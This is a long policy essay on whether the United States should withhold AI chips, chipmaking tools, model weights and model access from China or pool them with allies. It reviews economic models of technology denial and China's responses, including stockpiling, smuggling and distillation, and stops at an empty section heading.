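# Withholding AI Technology from Rivals or Pooling It Among Allies: Security Gains, Innovation Costs and the Effect of Maturity

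## The two strategies and what can be withheld or shared

A state that leads in a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, can try to turn its lead into security through technology denial or technology pooling. Denial means keeping the technology, its inputs or its know-how from a rival. States usually do this through export controls, legal rules that require a government licence before an item, know-how or access passes to a foreign person or country. Pooling means sharing technology, money, talent, information or access among allied states. Governments have tried both strategies with nuclear weapons, computers and satellites. Since 2022 the main case has been artificial intelligence (AI), in which the United States leads and China is the rival at which American policy is aimed. Much of the argument concerns compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models.

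A government can decide whether to deny technology to a rival separately from whether to pool it with allies, because the two policies apply to different countries. The United States planned to do both in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have exempted 18 partner countries from chip licensing while presuming that licences for China would be refused. Before 2018 it did almost neither. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that American firms from across the chip supply chain could sell China a wide range of products and services. In June 2026 the United States briefly tried denial without pooling, when export restrictions on two models from the AI company Anthropic also shut out customers in friendly countries. The AI safety institutes of Canada, Europe and Japan practise pooling without denial when they exchange methods for testing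 models, which benefits their governments without taking anything away from China.

A coalition is a group of allied states that share a technology, a set of controls, or both. Japan and the Netherlands have aligned their rules on chipmaking equipment with the American ones, but that alone does not give them American technology. Pooling means sharing a technology only within the coalition. Publishing an open-weight model is not pooling, because anyone with enough hardware, including the rival, can download its trained parameters and run them. Selling chips to a Gulf state outside the alliance also spreads the technology, but it is ordinary trade rather than pooling.

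### What a leader can take back

A government can share something on a trial basis if it can later withdraw it. Most of what matters in AI cannot be withdrawn once shared, so the decision to share it is final.

Chipmaking tools are furthest upstream in the supply chain. The best known are the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which print the finest circuit patterns. They are a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that is hard to replace. A machine already in a Chinese factory can keep making chips after a ban, although the supplier retains some weaker control through spare parts and maintenance. China already has a large stock of chipmaking equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and were still $4.2 billion in 2024. Conditions on how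 machines are used are a poor substitute for recalling them. Christian Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, points to older lithography machines that China is allowed to buy if it does not use them for advanced chips. Some industry experts say the same machines can make AI chips for Huawei, China's leading supplier.

Finished chips are the AI technology most often withheld. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect, licences can exclude a buyer, and computing operations can be counted. Control is much weaker after the sale, because export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses the chips and for what, and Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide no way to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes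 the same point about chips inside China. It cites an estimate that current policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories looked likely to make in 2026.

Engineers have proposed chips that would stop working without a renewed licence. One design that Ansari describes scatters 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each counting down an allowance of computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, or half a percent. But nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. Chips already in the field cannot be recalled, and their recipients can pass them on to third parties, which is known as retransfer.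 US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

When customers use chips remotely instead of buying them, the chips stay in the owner's building and the owner can end the service at once. For this reason, Chung, a former US intelligence officer, argues that American firms should lease compute to China and stop selling it chips. But customers keep whatever they have already trained, and a data centre abroad could be vulnerable to its host state. Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, reports the fear that a host state might steal model weights from an American data centre on its soil, or seize the site if its officials thought a breakthrough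 was near.

Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. No contract can guarantee that a recipient has deleted every copy, so a release of weights is permanent. Access to a running model is the easiest item on the list to revoke, because the developer keeps the weights, answers queries, and can cut off a customer or a whole country. The technology can still leak, though more slowly, if a customer saves the answers and trains another model on them, which is called distillation.

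Know-how moves with the people who have it and can't be taken back from them. The Congressional Research Service lists research, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the parts of the chip supply chain still open to China. According to its report, after the US blacklisted Huawei, the company sold its Honor business in 2020 and reportedly transferred research teams and design capabilities with it. The US never blacklisted Honor, which resumed working with American firms. The value of know-how to a recipient country depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to use the technology it receives.

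Information about threats and safety also cannot be retrieved once shared, but the sender seldom wants it back. A test for dangerous behaviour, for example, remains useful when others run it too. A description of an unrepaired software flaw is the exception, because it helps attackers as much as defenders.

### What counts as security

A leading state may pursue any of three security goals, and policies often advance one while setting back another. The first is a military or cyber advantage over its rival. The second is protection from misuse by criminals or terrorists and from models that escape their operators' control. The third is resilience, meaning its own side's ability to keep functioning under attack or after losing a supplier.

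Racing for advantage can weaken protection from misuse. Winter-Levy describes a US–China race that already gives both sides reasons to cut corners on safety. Guarding against misuse can also weaken resilience. The US government blocked Anthropic's model Mythos in June 2026 for fear that it would aid cyberattacks, but a model that finds software flaws can also help people repair them. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the government let some "trusted" American firms have the model two weeks later. A state that denies its rival one input may lose access to another that the rival supplies. In May 2025, Washington told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

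### US policy from October 2022 to December 2026

The steps up to August 2025 follow the chronology of the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: The Commerce Department requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for equipment to make them, going to China.
- October 2023: It extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: It adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and blacklists 140 more Chinese or China-linked entities.
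- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme.
- May 2025: The Trump administration abandons that rule.
- August 2025: It licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- Late 2025: It suspends for a year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms, and China suspends rare earth controls, by Chung's account.
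- December 2025: President Trump announces that China may buy the stronger H200, with a 25% fee for the US government, as the law firm Pillsbury reports; the same month brings Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains.
- January 2026: Commerce moves H200-class chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
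- June 2026: It restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifts the limits by the end of the month, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- July 2026: Three chip-control measures move into the annual defence bill and Beijing objects, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
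- November 2026: A new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.
- December 2026: The House's final defence bill includes all three measures, and Congress is on track to pass them within days, The Business Times reported on 9 December.

The November rule is an attempt to provide by law some of the recall that hardware does not yet offer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required once a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. The requirement covers later changes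 of use, even by a holder who had no part in the original sale, and data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips leak from those countries to China.

Of the three measures in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act concerns security mechanisms on chips, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Morrison Foerster sees the whole period as a steady widening of controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The H200 decision is a large exception because it allowed outright sale, the only channel through which the seller cannot later cut off access.

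### Who wants what

Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews to sort American opinion on AI exports into three approaches: control, diffusion and leverage. These approaches mainly concern countries that are neither close allies nor rivals, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Advocates of control would keep the most advanced chips, data centres and weights inside a small club that includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and probably allies with a key place in the industry such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In the terms used above, this is broad denial that leaves room for pooling among members. Its supporters are mostly national security officials and analysts who expect dramatic jumps in AI within a few years, and its best-known text is a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. If AI becomes as decisive as they expect,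 a data centre in the Gulf would be a vital asset that its host could seize, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They add that a race among four or five powers would leave less room for careful testing than a race between two. Winter-Levy notes that American dominance of the chip supply may not last, but supporters think the lead time, meaning how long a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability, is enough to justify control.

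Supporters of diffusion want American AI sold and published as widely and quickly as possible. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz oppose controls on model weights, and chipmakers resist wider controls on hardware. The commercial argument is that switching cloud and software suppliers is expensive, which favors early sellers, and that a buyer whom Washington refuses may find a Chinese seller. Specialists use the term "foreign availability" for whether a restricted item can be obtained from suppliers outside the controls. The other argument comes from economic history. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have shifted the balance of power slowly, through adoption across whole economies, so a head start on the newest version matters much less than it seems to.

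So the two camps could agree on every fact about chips and still disagree about timing. A delay of a year or two could be worth almost any commercial loss if a decisive jump is close, but it achieves little if the change takes decades, and the lost markets may not come back. Winter-Levy predicted that a stark demonstration of a new capability would strengthen the case for control. The Mythos episode fits that prediction, since an administration that had thrown out the Diffusion Rule a year earlier restricted a model because of its capabilities.

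Leverage means offering access to the technology in exchange for concessions. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would offer chips or model weights to countries that report AI incidents, guard their data centres and check who their customers are. Others would ask for more, from dropping Huawei to granting military bases. A government has to judge the technology's value correctly, because asking too much loses the deal to China and asking too little gives away a strategic asset for minor favours. The fees on H20 and H200 sales extend leverage to bargaining with the rival itself, which Winter-Levy's framework did not cover. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials object to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

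Positions in 2026 do not fall neatly into the three groups. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long wanted looser controls, and in 2025 the company, with White House support, lobbied an earlier chip measure out of the defence bill. Republican Senator Jim Banks leads the AI Overwatch Act. Mark Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues for making American AI indispensable everywhere. He accepts restrictions where the military uses are clear or the customer is an adversary government, but objects to restricting everyone else. Chung would combine strict denial towards China with sales to allies and third countries, and would rebuild something like CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

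This dispute predates AI. Hugo Meijer, drawing on primary sources that include 170 interviews, studied how the United States balanced security against trade in controlling defence-related exports to China. After the Cold War the United States became less able to stop such technology from spreading, and a growing coalition in Washington concluded that the controls needed streamlining. The coalition argued that lighter controls would sustain the defence and technology industries, which would keep the American military ahead. This view is usually called "run faster", as opposed to tightening controls to slow the rival down. Both sides wanted pre-eminence over China, but the loss of control over supply had changed the calculation. Supply of AI chips looks easier to control than supply of the goods Meijer studied, since Chung places virtually every critical step of advanced chip production inside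 the US-led coalition. The case for running faster is stronger for AI models, where Jamison sees the American lead narrowing.

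## When withholding technology from a rival improves security

A rival that receives better technology can use it to produce more goods, which may also benefit the country that supplied it, or to build more weapons. The case for withholding technology depends on how much of each the rival would do. Economists have recently studied this question with formal models, which are far simpler than the real contest over AI but have explicit assumptions. The models' results don't fully support either side of the American debate.

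### Arms, consumption and the size of the gap

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries, a technology leader and a laggard. Each country's effective resources are its labour multiplied by its productivity, written as H1 for the leader and H2 for the laggard. Better technology raises a country's ability to make weapons and consumer goods by the same proportion, so the model represents a technology transfer as a rise in H2 with H1 unchanged.

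The game has two stages. First, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Then the two countries simultaneously divide their resources between arms and consumer goods. With probability σ there is peace, each country consumes the goods it produced, and the arms are useless. With probability 1−σ the countries fight over their combined consumer goods and split them in proportion to their arms, so a country with 60% of the arms gets 60% of the goods.

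If peace were certain, nobody would arm and the leader would have no reason to refuse a transfer. When conflict is possible, each country arms until another weapon would cost it as much consumption as it expects the weapon to win. If the laggard can afford it, both countries end up with the same quantity of arms:

(1−σ)(H1 + H2) / 4

The leader is richer but has no reason to build more arms than the laggard, because when both sides are equally armed, an extra weapon has the same cost and the same gain for each. If H2 is smaller than this quantity, the laggard can't keep up. It puts all its resources into arms, produces no consumer goods, and depends on what it can take from the leader.

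The leader's payoff is the consumption it can expect, averaged over peace and conflict. When the laggard can afford to match the leader's arms, that payoff is

σH1 + (1−σ)(H1 + H2) / 4

which rises with H2. When the laggard puts everything into arms, the leader's payoff is

(H1 + H2) × [1 − √((1−σ)H2 / (H1 + H2))]²

which falls as H2 rises. Suppose the leader has resources of 100 and the chance of peace is one half. The formulas then give these results for four possible laggards:

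| Laggard's resources (H2) | Leader's arms | Laggard's arms | Leader's share in a conflict | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 1 | 86% | 87.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 10 | 57% | 68.1 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 65 | 25 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 | 75 |

The leader's payoff is highest against a very weak laggard and lowest, at 64.3, against one with resources of about 14. Below that level, the laggard puts every improvement in its technology into weapons, and the leader has to arm more in response. Above it, the laggard also produces consumer goods. The leader can expect to win some of those goods in a conflict, and their value grows faster than the leader's losses from the arms race.

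Whether a transfer benefits the leader therefore depends on where the laggard starts and how far the transfer raises it. Raising a laggard from 10 to 100 increases the leader's payoff from 68.1 to 75. Raising it only to 20 cuts the payoff to 65, and the leader gains only if the transfer raises the laggard above about 45. If the laggard starts at 1, no transfer helps the leader, because even full equality lowers its payoff from 87.3 to 75. The case for refusal is stronger when peace is less secure. When conflict is certain (σ = 0), even raising the laggard from 10 to 100 lowers the leader's payoff, from 53.7 to 50.

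Leaders are therefore more likely to block transfers when the gap is large, peace is insecure and the laggard has little absorptive capacity. Low absorptive capacity counts against a transfer in the model because a weak country that gets only a small boost puts it into weapons, whereas one that absorbs technology well advances far enough to have an economy worth sharing in. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", in which the leader refuses technology to the countries that are furthest behind and least able to absorb it.

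The leader always loses from an improvement that helps the laggard make only weapons. Better civilian technology draws the laggard's resources away from arms while the leader arms more, so the leader is always willing to share an improvement that helps only civilian production, and the laggard may refuse it. It is harder to determine whether the leader should share dual-use technologies such as AI.

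### How far the result reaches

When the model is applied directly to AI, its case for withholding technology is weakest for China, the main target of US restrictions. China is a close rival with a large research base and a strong record of absorbing technology, and in the model the leader gains from sharing with such a rival. There are good reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

The payoff counts consumption and gives no value to military superiority. When H2 is 100, the laggard has as many weapons as the leader, yet the leader is better off than when H2 is 10 because it consumes more. A government that wants a military advantage for its own sake, the first of the security goals described earlier, would refuse the same transfer.

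The gain from sharing with a near-equal also depends on how much each extra unit of resources adds to the output of consumer goods. In the basic model, this amount is constant. Camacho and colleagues also solved a version in which conflict is certain and each extra unit adds less than the last. When that effect was strong enough, the leader lost from every improvement in the laggard's technology, however narrow the gap. The case for denying technology to a distant laggard holds in both versions.

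The relative size of the countries also matters. The example assumes that both have equal amounts of labour. If the laggard has more than three times the leader's labour and could absorb the technology fully, the leader always offers it, because the leader could seize so many more goods in a conflict. China has about four times the American population, so the model, taken literally, implies that the United States would offer China all its technology. Few strategists would accept that, which is a reason to use the model for the direction of effects and not for its thresholds.

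To test their predictions, Camacho and colleagues used patents that inventors from one country filed in another between 1995 and 2018 as a proxy for technology transfer. They used sanctions between two countries as a proxy for the risk of conflict. They classed countries in the top half of world patenting as leaders and the rest as laggards. They measured the gap between a leader and a laggard by the difference in their patent counts, and the laggard's absorptive capacity by its own count.

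Sanctions alone made no clear difference to patent flows. But where sanctions were in place, fewer patents went from leaders to laggards when the gap was wider, and more when the laggard had greater capacity. In the fullest estimates, doubling the gap was associated with about 6% fewer patents, and doubling the laggard's capacity with about 17% more. Both results fit the theory, and most of the alternative tests gave similar results. But the effect of capacity was no longer statistically significant when only the top and bottom quarters of countries were compared.

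This evidence gives the model modest support. Companies file patents abroad mainly to protect a market, and most patents have nothing to do with weapons. The laggard's patent count is also part of both key measures, the gap and capacity, which makes their effects hard to separate. Before the researchers added capacity to the estimates, the effect of the gap was only an eighth as large. China is among the ten largest patenting countries in the data, so American patents filed there do not count as transfers from a leader to a laggard. Even a perfect fit would show only that technology flows as the model predicts, not that the countries that withheld it became safer.

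### Which goods are worth restricting

Governments usually make these decisions one product at a time. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, ask how heavily a government should tax exports of a particular dual-use good. In their model, each country's defence department buys goods alongside households, and the government cares about both its people's consumption and its military strength relative to the rival's.

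An exporter who sells to the rival's armed forces makes the home country less secure but bears none of that cost, much as a factory owner may not pay for pollution. An export tax corrects this by raising the price the foreign military pays. The tax also has a domestic cost, because some exported parts return home inside imported products, which then become more expensive. Apart from the usual commercial reasons for taxing exports, and in simplified notation, the best tax is

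(w × m − d) / e

Here m is the share of sales that ends up with the rival's military, including sales that pass through other industries first, and d is the share that returns to domestic buyers. The weight w is how much the government values the military contest relative to consumption, and e measures how easily buyers can switch to another supplier. The result is the tax as a share of the price the buyer pays.

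Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chip exports to China. They suppose that roughly 20 cents of each dollar of sales goes to the Chinese military and roughly 10 cents comes back to the United States in electronics. If w is 1 and e is 2, the security part of the tax is (0.20 − 0.10)/2, or 5% of the price. If rising tension doubles w, the tax rises to 15%. If w stays at 1 but China can easily replace the chips, so that e is 10, the tax falls to 1%. If the government gives the contest less than half the weight of consumption, a tax is no longer justified, because the cost to domestic buyers is larger than the security gain.

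Governments seldom set such finely adjusted taxes. When the only choices are unrestricted sales and a ban, Alekseev and Lin find that a ban can be the better option if the ideal tax is high enough. The 25% fee on H200 sales to China is closer in form to the tax in their model than the earlier presumption of refusal was, although Washington introduced the fee to permit sales.

They also turned the formula into a measure of military use for thousands of traded goods, using American defence contracts and data on how easily buyers switch between suppliers. Aluminium powders, warships and tanks scored highest. The measure predicted which goods were on the European Union's dual-use list in 2018 much better than a simple count of sales to the military.

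Semiconductors scored lower than might be expected, given that the EU put them in the top tier of its list of goods critical on the battlefield in Ukraine. The semiconductors on that list averaged around the 74th percentile for military use, compared with the 95th for radio electronics. Alekseev and Lin explain that armies can use civilian chips instead and can stockpile them easily. They add that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation but not for weapons production. The model doesn't include innovation, so it leaves out the strongest argument for withholding AI chips, which concerns what a rival could develop with them.

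### How much difference export policy makes

To estimate the size of these effects, Alekseev and Lin fitted a larger version of the model to the United States, China and the rest of the world, using 2018 military spending. They inferred from that spending that the United States values victory in a conflict with China at about 2.5 times its annual economic output. This estimate is loose, since it drops to 36% of annual output if the calculation ignores existing stocks of weapons.

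They then simulated several policies:

- **Acting alone.** American export taxes on China raised US military strength relative to China's by 1.7%. Chinese export taxes on the United States raised China's relative strength by 2.1%, and did much more damage to the other side's consumption.
- **Coordinated controls.** When US allies set export taxes jointly with Washington, the effect of American policy became three times as large as that of China's.
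- **Reshipping.** When goods could reach the rival through third countries, the effects fell by more than half.
- **Stockpiles.** Without existing stocks of military equipment, the effect of trade policy doubled, since armed forces that can't draw on old equipment depend more on new supplies.
- **Industrial policy.** Domestic taxes and subsidies that shifted resources from export industries to defence raised relative military strength by 11%. By the researchers' reckoning this is about five times as powerful as trade policy, because most defence production is domestic.

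So withholding technology can work in this model, but a country acting alone gains little, and even that gain depends on how the rival's government reacts. The basic simulations assume the rival spends a fixed share of household income on its military. When Alekseev and Lin let the government raise that share to protect its armed forces, the military effect shrank to 0.3% and the rival's households bore more of the loss.

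A rival's armed forces may need only a small part of the country's total compute. If AI chips become scarce, the state can send the ones it has to military projects and leave commercial developers short. Withholding chips would then slow the rival's wider AI industry well before it slowed the military projects that the leading country fears most. It could still weaken the military later if the armed forces rely on commercial models and on engineers trained in commercial companies.

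The figures also describe the average effect of taxes across many goods in a single period, so they can't show what would happen if one product, such as an advanced AI chip, gave its owner a sudden military advantage.

### Influencing a rival's research over time

A rival can also develop the technology itself. In *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, Bai, Jin and Lu examine how a government can use trade policy to influence research in another country. People in their model do research when they expect future profits to repay the cost. The home government can tax trade and subsidise research, while the foreign government does not respond. The aim is economic welfare, and the model includes no military contest, but the mechanism is directly relevant to technology controls.

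Suppose the home country is still building up its own technology and would like the foreign country to do less research and more production. In the main case the researchers analyse, a high export tax today discourages foreign research today. It makes goods abroad expensive now compared with later, which raises foreign interest rates and makes long-term investment less attractive. But if foreigners expect a high export tax in the future, they do more research now. The best policy is therefore for the government to announce a path of taxes in advance and keep to it, with smaller increases later on than it would be tempted to impose when the time came.

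Many governments can't make such a promise credible, because foreign companies know that governments have a reason to raise the tax again each year. Bai and colleagues show that a government in this position should also subsidise domestic research. Better technology at home makes future exports cheaper, which discourages foreign research without any promise about taxes.

American chip policy since 2022 looks much more like the case without commitment. Washington has alternately tightened and loosened its controls, so a Chinese company deciding whether to develop its own AI chip cannot count on American supply. If it expects the restrictions to last, it can expect customers for its own chip. Under the model's logic, the prospect of permanent denial could encourage the research it is meant to prevent, although the model does not establish how restricted firms have actually responded.

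The researchers also use semiconductors to illustrate import policy. In a world of two countries, the United States would tax Chinese chips to make chip research in China less profitable. If both countries sell chips to the rest of the world, each has a reason to tax the other's chips. Each would also tax other countries' goods in a sector such as textiles, to draw its rival's research into that sector. If the other government retaliates, both countries end up worse off.

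### What the leader is trying to achieve

Much of the disagreement over denial arises because models assume different goals. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, model both research incentives and the knowledge countries gain through trade. In their simulation, US controls on dual-use exports lead Chinese companies to do more research, but the loss of foreign knowledge outweighs that gain. The simulated controls slow China at a smaller cost to the United States, with real income falling by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

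They then asked which taxes on trade with China would be best for the United States. If the only aim is to raise American income, the best policy is to subsidise exports to China in sectors such as information technology and machinery, because larger sales support American research. US income then rises by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. If the United States also wants to make China poorer, the best policy is to tax exports heavily enough to stop the trade. US income then rises by only 1.43%, while China's falls by 1.05%.

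The best policy for the same economy therefore reverses depending on whether the government counts its rival's loss as a gain. Better data on chips or patents won't settle that question. A government that expects a serious military contest may reasonably accept lower income to keep its rival weaker, while one that thinks war is unlikely would give up a lot of income for little added security. National income is also a crude measure of a rival's strength, since a country can become richer without becoming more dangerous, or the reverse.

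In some cases a leader can gain by helping the other country learn. *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024) finds that a country should lower its export tax when its exports help the other country become more productive and it benefits from that higher productivity. These conditions fit trade with an ally better than trade with a military rival.

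### How soon the technology would matter

Withholding a technology is also more valuable when the rival could turn it into military power before the conflict the leader fears. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* applies this reasoning to countries that keep trading during a war. Weapons and food can affect the fighting as soon as they arrive, while other goods take much longer to add to an enemy's strength. Britain at first let its companies sell cotton, jute and steel to Germany during the First World War because it expected the war to end before Germany could put them to military use, but the war lasted more than four years.

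The same test distinguishes between the AI technologies a leader might withhold. Finished chips can be used soon after they reach a data centre, and access to a model is useful at once. Chipmaking machines take longer to matter, because a factory must install them and its staff must learn to produce good chips, but their effects last for years. A government worried about a crisis soon has most reason to restrict chips and model access, while one planning for decades of rivalry has more reason to restrict machines and know-how. Both choices depend on a forecast of when a conflict might come, and the British example shows how wrong such a forecast can be.

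Alekseev and Lin's formula also accounts for substitutes. The estimate cited earlier put permitted H200 sales at more than double China's own expected output, which suggests that China could not quickly replace American chips. That makes denial more effective in the short run, but the estimate does not show that China's military would go without chips or that the shortage would last.

### When denial changes the risk of war

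The models of Camacho and colleagues and of Alekseev and Lin both assume that the leader's actions don't change the chance of conflict. But a country that loses access to important technology may see the restriction as a hostile act, or may have less to lose from a war. A fairly small increase in the risk of war can cancel the benefit of denial. In the worked example, refusing to raise a laggard from 10 to 20 saves the leader about 3 units of consumption. If the refusal also lowered the chance of peace from 50% to 40%, the leader's payoff would drop from 68.1 to 64.6, slightly less than the 65 it would have had after the transfer.

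Other economists have built models in which trade and the risk of war affect each other. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) combines a standard model of trade with negotiations in which countries try to avoid a conflict. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) applies this approach to Russia and Ukraine, and finds that Ukraine's move away from trade with Russia after 2014 reduced the economic damage Ukraine would suffer in a war but made a war more likely. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds more generally that greater trade between countries makes conflict less likely and less intense.

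These findings weaken the case for cutting off trade broadly, but they are less relevant to narrow restrictions. Ukraine was reducing its dependence on a stronger neighbour, which is different from a technology leader withholding a few products. The United States could deny China advanced chips and still trade with it in most other goods. Denial could also make war less likely if it left the rival too weak to expect victory. None of these studies measures the effect of chip controls on the risk of war between the United States and China.

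The models also give other countries a limited role. Camacho and colleagues include only the leader and the laggard, so no ally can help enforce a restriction and no outsider can supply what the leader withholds. They suggest adding a third country as a next step. Alekseev and Lin simulate a coalition, but they give the rest of the world no military power of its own and assume allies will join the policy.

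Finally, none of the models covers the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Camacho and colleagues study a single transfer in a single period, and in the basic model of Bai and colleagues, progress rises only in proportion to research. If advanced AI makes researchers much more productive, a one-year delay could grow into a much larger lead, and denial would be worth more than these calculations indicate. But if the rival can learn quickly from published research or copy a finished model, the delay could disappear within months.

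## How a restricted rival responds

Withholding technology rarely cuts a rival off completely. The rival can stockpile before a ban, smuggle after it, rent what it cannot import, turn to other suppliers, manage with less, copy finished products or build its own industry. Chinese companies have tried all of these with AI. Most of them work within months but replace only part of the lost supply. A domestic chip industry could in principle replace American supply altogether, but it takes many years to build.

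### Stockpiles and other suppliers

A stockpile helps immediately, provided the buyer acts before the ban. China, for example, bought large numbers of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit within earlier US limits. Between the chip's introduction in 2024 and Washington's new licence requirement in April 2025, Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. By Epoch AI's count, these chips had the same computing power as about 220,000 Nvidia H100s.

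AI chips lose their value quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, new chips are more than four times as fast as three-year-old ones. An owner of old chips can match that speed by running more of them, but has to pay for the extra electricity and space.

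Buying elsewhere is harder with AI chips than with most goods. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead, but both are American companies under the same controls. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the US government also claimed authority over lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government adopted comparable rules.

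### Smuggling

Smugglers respond to new restrictions within months. The Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that they moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the roughly three months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales. Epoch AI itself estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI compute. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

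Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The two results support each other, but both depend heavily on quantities that nobody has observed.

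An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also relied on grey-market data. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers warned that these data were probably unreliable. A mismatch in trade statistics is a separate clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

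Enforcement comes long after the shipments. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip trafficking, notes that investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

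Smuggled chips resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Many sellers also deal in small lots. One told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, enough for a research team but far too few for a large training cluster.

### Managing with less, and copying

Developers can also reduce the compute they need. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that this has weakened export controls as a whole, because AI now improves through better algorithms as well as better hardware. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used savings in memory and artificially generated training data to release a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors. Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but argues that the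 limit matters less than Washington assumes.

In a more recent example, Z.ai, a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. The model is built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion.

Efficiency doesn't necessarily close the gap with the leader, though. American labs can use the same techniques once they learn of them, and with more chips they can run more experiments and train larger models. A rival's models can therefore improve and still be just as far behind. The improvement may be enough if the rival needs a particular capability, such as finding software flaws, rather than the best model.

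Copying another model by distillation also saves compute. A rival can start as soon as a developer offers a model to the public, but it can't distill a model that the developer keeps private. The developer can also detect and block customers who collect answers in bulk. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at this, and their safeguards have slowed Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

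### Renting chips abroad

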